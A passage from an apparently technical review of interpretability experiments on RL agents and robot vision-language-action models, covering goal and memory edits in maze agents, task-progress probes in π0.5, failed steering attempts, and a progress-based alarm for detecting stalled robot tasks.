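The two kinds of signal can still be closely related. As the agent makes its pushes, fewer squares remain in the plan, so the plan's length could be used to estimate how much of the task is left. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network probably estimates its future reward by counting the active squares, but they don't report testing this.

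Plans also matter more than progress markers in deciding whether a network is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in the path-channel study that this network is one, because it extends competing routes and selects among them by the strength of their activations. In 2024, they had concluded with low confidence that it did not search by generating several plans and comparing their values. The disagreement is over whether these activation strengths count as an explicitly represented objective. The strengths don't include the penalty for each step used in training, and the network favors short routes only because these usually connect a box to a target first.

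### Moving the goal in a maze

A much smaller edit can change where an agent goes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner in training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Eleven of the 128 channels halfway through the network seemed to mark the cheese's position.

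Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5, at a position away from the cheese in a single channel, and the agent often went to that position instead. They could also move this target around the maze. A random fault would be unlikely to send the agent to the location they had chosen.

The control was only partial, however. The agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner, and it sometimes ignored the false location, just as it sometimes ignored the real cheese. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the typical probability that the agent would choose each correct step towards a target was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

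They had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand, so it was important to test real values too. They replaced the activity of all 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. That 11% comes from other differences between the mazes, so the cheese's location accounts for most of the effect. However, the figures count any change of action, not just changes towards the new location.

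This network receives the whole maze as input, so the cheese channels could just repeat information from that input. The edits are therefore evidence about a goal location rather than a memory.

### Giving an agent memories of a maze

An experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, comes closer to overwriting a memory. They trained recurrent agents to find a goal in 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them. After reaching the goal, an agent returned to the start of the same maze with its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had learned. An agent starting with an empty memory most often took about 250 steps to settle on a good route.

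The researchers copied the hidden state of an agent that had already settled and gave it to an agent at the start. The most common settling time fell to about 50 steps. This resembles the experiment in which a second agent used a blind navigator's memory, but here the copied state went into the same network, with no extra training.

To find out which part of the state mattered, they used *canonical correlation analysis*. This method finds combinations of units that vary as closely as possible with combinations of another set of measurements, in this case the shape of the agent's route. They then changed the copied state in two ways:

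| Starting state | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 steps |
| Full copy | about 50 steps |
| Copy with only the route-related dimensions kept and the rest randomised | about 50 steps |
| Copy with only the route-related dimensions randomised | about 250 steps |

Randomising the route-related dimensions removed the gain. Randomising the rest of the state did no visible harm, so the route-related dimensions were enough to produce the gain, and general damage doesn't explain this pattern.

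The experiment still tests the effect of a useful memory more than that of a false one. In a sharper test, researchers would copy in the state from a different maze and predict which wrong turns the agent should make. The route-related dimensions may also hold several things, such as the goal's position and the agent's habits along the way, so the result doesn't identify a separate record of reaching the goal.

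### Readable signals that give little control

Attempts to steer robot policies through their task-progress signals have failed even when probes read those signals well. One possible reason is that a signal remains readable after the point where the network uses it. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order. The training data had no labels for the place an agent was heading to, but a linear probe could read this subgoal from a six-layer network trained on agents in a grid world. The probe's performance improved up to layer 4 and remained strong through the last layer.

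For each subgoal, they also trained a matrix U that changes the state e at one layer:

e′ = e + Ue

Switching these matrices on in the right order made the network visit places in longer sequences and new combinations. This worked best when Kobayashi and colleagues applied the matrices near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal was still easy to read near the end. They suggest that the network takes several layers to turn a subgoal into individual movements. By the last layer, it may have mostly finished doing so, which would make it too late to change the subgoal.

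A failed edit in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a signal. The successful edits also need some caution, because the researchers trained each U to produce the right behaviour without restricting it to the direction that the probe read. Each U may have created a new way to control the network instead of overwriting the existing subgoal.

In another case, the signal is readable and lasting, but there is no good evidence that the network uses it. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied a small *world model*, a recurrent network that learns to predict what an agent will observe next. In its 256-unit hidden state, a linear probe found a direction that tracks "confusion", meaning that the model's recent predictions have been poor. A simple formula explains 80% of the variation in the probe's score:

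C_t = s_t + 0.95s_(t−1) + 0.95²s_(t−2) + …

where s is 1 on a step when the model's surprise is above its median and 0 on other steps. This makes the signal a kind of counter whose old entries fade, with a surprise from 13 steps ago counting about half as much as a new one. The current surprise alone explains only 52%.

Aadithiyan removed the component along this direction and compared the result with removing 50 random directions at a matched scale. The probe's confusion score fell by 0.586, while the average change for the random directions was 0.001. Replacing the component with a value from a real state with the opposite level of confusion changed the score by 0.761. In the abstract, Aadithiyan presents these results as confirmation that the model uses the signal.

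The test measures the edit's effect with the same probe that supplied the direction. Removing the component that a linear probe uses will change that probe's score whether or not the rest of the network uses it. A random direction in 256 units barely overlaps with the probe's direction, so removing it will hardly change the score. A large gap between the two effects is therefore almost guaranteed. A second measure, whether the edit flips a decision to check a real observation, has the same problem because that decision comes from comparing the probe's score with a threshold.

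The later effects are more informative. Half of the change in the score remained ten steps after the edit, so the recurrent state carries the signal forward. This is not evidence that the controller uses the signal.

Removing the confusion direction had no more effect than removing a random one on two other measures that don't depend on the probe: how far the model's imagined future drifts from what really happens, and how well the model reconstructs the next observation. The edit also had no clear effect on the error in predicting the next step in any of five separately trained models. Aadithiyan concludes in the appendix that the signal identifies states where the model is unreliable but does not cause the unreliability.

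## Task progress in robot models that follow language instructions

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* makes one of the most explicit claims that a robot model has an internal marker of task progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied π0.5, one of the two robot policies in the event-feature experiments. π0.5 is built on PaliGemma, a general vision-language model whose language part has 18 layers. The team used a version fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated set of ten tabletop tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, with 500 recorded demonstrations per task.

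They trained linear probes to predict the share of time remaining in an episode, τ = 1 − t/T. For each step, they ran the recorded observation through the model and averaged a layer's activations over all the tokens, which are the pieces of image and text that the model processes. In the language layers, this gives 2,048 numbers, and the probe predicts τ from a weighted sum of them. They fitted one probe per layer and tested it on the 20% of episodes they had held out.

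Progress was easiest to read from the early vision layers and the first few language layers. At layer 0, the start of the language part, the probe explained 95% of the variation in τ (an R² of 0.95). In a separate test, a probe fitted to 50 episodes of a condiment-pouring task had an R² of 0.807 and an average error of 0.103 on 100 episodes from outside the training distribution. Always guessing 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25.

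Their two controls are weaker than they look. A linear probe on the raw observations had an average error of 11.97 for a quantity that only ranges from 0 to 1. Guessing a constant would have been far more accurate, so we can learn little from this result about what the observations contain. Their probes also did much worse on labels shuffled across all steps, but any probe would fail on such labels in new episodes.

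### A signal without a memory

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe π0.5 as receiving the current camera images, the arm's readings of its own state and the instruction, but nothing from earlier steps. The probe therefore can't be reading a record that the controller carries forward.

This matters when two stages of a task look alike. If a robot has to press a button and return to its starting position, the scene may be the same before and after the press, and if so, the probe necessarily gives the same output both times. *KeyMemVLA* (2026) describes this problem and lists several robot models that handle it with a memory of past steps or an explicit estimate of the current stage.

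Bhardwaj and colleagues also looked for the signal at different points in training. They compared PaliGemma alone, π0.5 before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned π0.5, and a fine-tuned version of its predecessor, π0. A probe could read progress from all four. In the abstract, they emphasise that the signal is already present in PaliGemma before any robot training. In the results section, they emphasise that probing worked much better on the three robot models than on PaliGemma, and about equally well across the three, and they credit large-scale robot training with establishing the signal.

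These findings are compatible, but the PaliGemma result weakens the claim that the probe has found a progress marker. PaliGemma alone has no robot to control or task to track, but it can still represent a pear on a plate differently from a pear on a table. In these demonstrations, the pear is on the table first and on the plate later, so the probe may be detecting how finished the scene looks. Robot training could make that easier to detect just by making the model represent the arm and objects more precisely. A controller could use such a signal, but it is better described as a measure of how finished the scene looks than of how far the robot has got.

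### How well a clock would do

Since the label is a fraction of elapsed time, a clock that knows only the step number can predict it well if the episodes have similar lengths. Suppose that the average length is μ and the clock predicts 1 − t/μ. In an episode of length T, its error at step t is

(t/T) · |1 − T/μ|

The fraction t/T averages one half over an episode, so the clock's average error is half the relative difference between the episode's length and the average length. If the average length is 100 steps, the clock's average error in a 90-step episode is 0.05. If c is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, and every episode counts equally, the clock's R² is 1 − 4c². The average errors in this table assume that the lengths follow a bell curve.

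| Spread of episode lengths (c) | Clock's average error | Clock's R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.64 |

A predictor that used only elapsed time would match the layer-0 probe's R² of 0.95 if episode lengths had a spread of about 11%. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report a score for such a predictor, so the 0.95 alone doesn't show that the probe uses any information about the state of the task.

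A network without memory can't count steps, but the arm's position may show how much time has passed, as gaze direction did for the agents in the timing task.

This problem has already appeared in research on video. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) compared trained networks with a rule that looks up the average progress at each frame number in the training videos. On videos of cooking and of actions such as diving or dog-walking, the networks generally did no better than this rule. Some recurrent networks did better with random noise than with the video itself, because with noise they could only count frames.

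Results were slightly better on surgical videos, where two of the networks narrowly beat the frame counter and predictions shifted when the first instrument or the bag for the removed tissue came into view. On artificial videos of a progress bar, which ranged from 19 to 145 frames, the frame counter's average error was 12.9 percentage points, and every trained network beat it. Networks can evidently learn progress from images when the images show it clearly and video lengths vary enough.

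Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their label mixes elapsed time with completion. They cite the probe's response to changed instructions as partial evidence against a pure time signal. A simulator would allow a more direct test, in which the fruit is placed on the plate while the arm stays at its starting position. If the probe's estimate of the remaining time falls, the estimate depends on the objects. If it doesn't fall, the estimate probably depends on the arm.

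### New tasks and changed instructions

Bhardwaj and colleagues say in their abstract that a single probe generalises to unseen tasks. To test this, they fitted probes on every combination of one to nine of the ten tasks and scored them on the rest. With one training task, the average R² on the others was about 0.05. It rose to about 0.37 with three tasks and then levelled off. The best combination of eight tasks reached about 0.85, but it was picked from 45 combinations by its score on the test tasks. Some combinations had a negative R², which is worse than always guessing the average. The test tasks were also new only to the probe, because the policy's fine-tuning data covered all ten.

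The instruction test changed the object named in the command, for example from "pear" to "apple", but kept the images the same. The layer-0 probe's readings barely changed. This is unsurprising if layer 0 means the input to the first language layer, as the paper's notation suggests. Words and images have not yet interacted there, so changing a word can only shift a linear probe's reading by the same amount in every scene.

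They then trained a new probe at layer 10 on data that included the changed instructions, labelled τ = 1 for "no progress". This probe stayed near 1 when the instruction named the wrong object and fell normally when it named the right one, although its R² was only 0.33. The same method failed in layers 0 to 4 and worked about equally well across the middle and most of the later layers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call this *strong decodability*, but their definition requires a probe to respond correctly to altered inputs without retraining, and this probe had learned that response from examples. The probe does show that the middle layers contain information about whether the named object matches the scene.

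The policy seems to make little use of that information. In ten episodes of the fruit task, Bhardwaj and colleagues named a different fruit, and the robot reached for the original one every time. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of two objects, the robot grasped the right object in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the old location. In this task at least, the network can encode a mismatch between the instruction and the scene while the robot still makes its usual movement.

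### The failed steering

Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the progress signal at layer 0 to test whether the policy uses it. As in the Sokoban experiments, they made the smallest change that would move the probe's reading to a chosen value. They advanced the signal by 0.2, a fifth of the task, in five demonstrations with five injections each.

Separate probes at layers 1 to 17 showed no change in progress. The edited policy's actions also remained far from the movements that the demonstration makes a fifth of a task later, while an unedited baseline's actions were close to them. It isn't clear from the paper whether the baseline received the current observation or the later one. If it received the later one, an edit with no effect would give this result, but if it received the current one, the edit made the actions worse.

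The simplest explanation is that the policy doesn't use the signal. It can choose its next movement based on the positions of the arm and the objects, without estimating how much of the task remains.

But the edit may also have used the wrong direction or layer. The best direction for reading a signal may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the signal changes. Suppose unit 1 holds progress plus some noise, and unit 2 holds the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). To raise the reading by 0.2, an edit along these weights adds (0.1, −0.1), whereas real progress would add (0.2, 0). A later layer that uses only unit 1 would receive half the intended change.

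In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of several robot models, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words and tried to restore the goal by adding a single direction to the backbone's activations. The result depended heavily on the layer. A pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed, but at layer 2 the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 139 with the real instruction.

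The form of the edit mattered too. In SmolVLA, a smaller robot model, adding the same direction at every word position failed in all 150 episodes, while adding a different vector at each position worked in 26 of 50. If Grant and colleagues had tried only the single direction in SmolVLA, or only the later layers in π0.5, they might have concluded that the goal signal had no effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their own negative result as narrow because it covers only one direction, one layer and one edit size.

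The policy may also use other copies of the progress signal. The edit changed only one direction in the activations. The rest still encoded the current scene, so later layers could recompute the true progress. The unchanged probe readings at layers 1 to 17 are consistent with this. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the edit should persist unless a later layer cancels it. Since their readings didn't change, the later probes probably decoded progress from other directions.

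Copying the whole layer-0 state from a later moment in the same episode would help separate these explanations. This should make the policy act as if it were at the later moment. Researchers could then copy smaller and smaller parts of the state to see which ones the effect depends on. If the effect remains when they leave out everything that predicts progress, the policy probably doesn't need the progress signal.

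Another approach is to edit the image instead of the activations. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random parts of the camera images and measure how much a policy's actions change. If blurring the plate changed the progress reading but not the actions, the policy would be unlikely to depend on that part of the signal.

### Copying a goal from another task

Grant and colleagues also copied activations between tasks in π0.5's action expert, which has 1,024 dimensions. In the last layer, layer 17, they found the 20 dimensions that best distinguished four tasks. The analysis they used to choose these dimensions identified the right task 71.9% of the time, versus about 25% for guessing. They then copied values from one task into a run of another, using five pairs of tasks that the robot normally completed every time.

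| Dimensions copied | Success at the current task |
|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0% in four of the five pairs |
| 20 that distinguish the tasks | 100% in three pairs, 67% in a fourth |
| 15 linked to movement along the x, y and z axes | Same pattern as for the 20 |

Grant and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the layer represents the goal separately from the movements, but they add that it doesn't establish direct control over the goal. In the three pairs with 100% success, the copied goal clearly did not redirect the robot.

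Even the claim of separation is doubtful, because copying in the 15 movement dimensions from another task was also harmless. If those dimensions determined the robot's movements, the copied values should have disrupted the movements. Perhaps 15 or 20 dimensions out of 1,024 are too few to matter when the others carry the same information. Copying 20 random dimensions would be a useful comparison. Copying at the last layer may also be too late to change a goal.

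Copying all the dimensions shifted the robot's movements toward those of the source task. In a larger experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the expert's activations at its last two layers on every step of 1,968 episodes. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements were closer to those of the source task than to those of its own task 99.6% of the time, compared with around 50% when the replacements were random vectors of the same length. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

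Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the model stores movement programs tied to fixed coordinates. But replacing the whole of the last layer determines almost everything about the output, so this edit is close to playing back recorded movements, and a playback would also miss an object that someone had moved. The robot's behaviour without edits is better evidence for their conclusion. For example, it reached for the old location after they swapped two objects.

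### An alarm for stalled tasks

A progress signal can be useful for monitoring a robot even if the robot's policy ignores it. Bhardwaj and colleagues built an alarm that compares the probe's reading with the progress expected at that time:

V(t) = τ_probe − (1 − t/E[T])

where E[T] is the expected length of the task. Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps and the probe's reading gets stuck at 0.6. By step 80 the expected value is 0.2, so V is 0.4. The alarm goes off when V exceeds a chosen threshold.

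The researchers tested it by adding noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches to the camera images partway through an attempt. The comparison included two versions of SAFE, a detector trained on activations from both normal and disturbed attempts. Two other detectors learned what normal activations look like. One measured how far activations were from the normal range, and the other, an autoencoder, tried to reconstruct them. The table gives the AUC for tasks or disturbances that were not in the detectors' training data. Each attempt's score is the highest value the detector gave during that attempt.

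| Detector | New tasks, single moments | New tasks, whole attempts | New disturbances, single moments | New disturbances, whole attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress alarm | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.960 |
| SAFE, simple network | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.641 | 0.857 |
| Distance from normal | 0.859 | 0.719 | – | – |
| Autoencoder | 0.796 | 0.778 | – | – |

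The progress alarm did best on new disturbances, and the simpler version of SAFE did best on new tasks. This is a good result for the progress alarm, given that it needs no examples of failure.

It is less clear how much the probe contributes. If τ_probe were stuck at 0.5 in every attempt, V would still rise with time. With an expected length of 100 steps, V would be 0.5 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 200. Failed attempts usually continue until a time limit, so a plain timer could separate many of them from successes. This could help explain why the alarm did better on whole attempts than on single moments. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their alarm with one that goes off whenever a task takes too long, which would be the fair comparison.

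The disturbances also changed the images that the probe reads. For blur, the alarm's AUC at single moments was 0.994, perhaps because blurred images changed the probe's output directly, before the robot had made any mistake. If so, the alarm would be useful for detecting blurred images, but this result wouldn't show that it detects stalled progress.

*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, addresses part of this problem. It tested the same kind of alarm on 600 simulated attempts by π0.5, half of them failures, and on six tasks with a real robot. It reports AUCs of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on the real robot. Both are lower than the whole-attempt scores in the first study, possibly because the corrupted images in that study made detection easier, although the two studies differ in other ways.

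The alarm works if the reading differs when the robot is failing, even if the policy doesn't use the signal. A separate vision model could produce a similar reading from the same cameras. The advantage of using the policy's own activations is that the robot has already computed them. In the follow-up, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the probe ran 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors based on an external model.

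The alarm depends on what the probe follows. If the probe mostly follows the position of the arm, a robot that makes all the usual movements with an empty gripper would appear to progress on schedule, and the alarm would stay silent.

### Progress estimates that control the robot

Other robot systems from 2026 use a progress estimate by design. In *Long-Term Memory for VLA-based Agents in Open-World Task Execution* (2026), a small added network is trained to predict how far the robot is through a subtask, again measured in time steps, from the vision-language model's final activations and the arm's state. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system ends the subtask and starts the next one. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) also switches subtasks at a threshold, but ignores an isolated spike in the estimate.

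*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) is closer to a probe because it leaves the policy frozen. It trains a detector to determine whether a game-playing agent has completed a task, and the detector signals completion only after two confident predictions in a row. However, the detector is a large vision-language model that receives four earlier frames as well as the policy's activations. It could recognise a completed task from the frames alone, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the policy represents completion.

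In the two systems with a threshold, overwriting the progress estimate would change what the robot does, because the designers connected the estimate to the switch between subtasks. This doesn't show that the part of the network that chooses individual movements uses progress. The estimate could also be wrong. A network that has learned from time-based labels that a grasp is usually over after 40 steps might start the next subtask while the object is still on the table.
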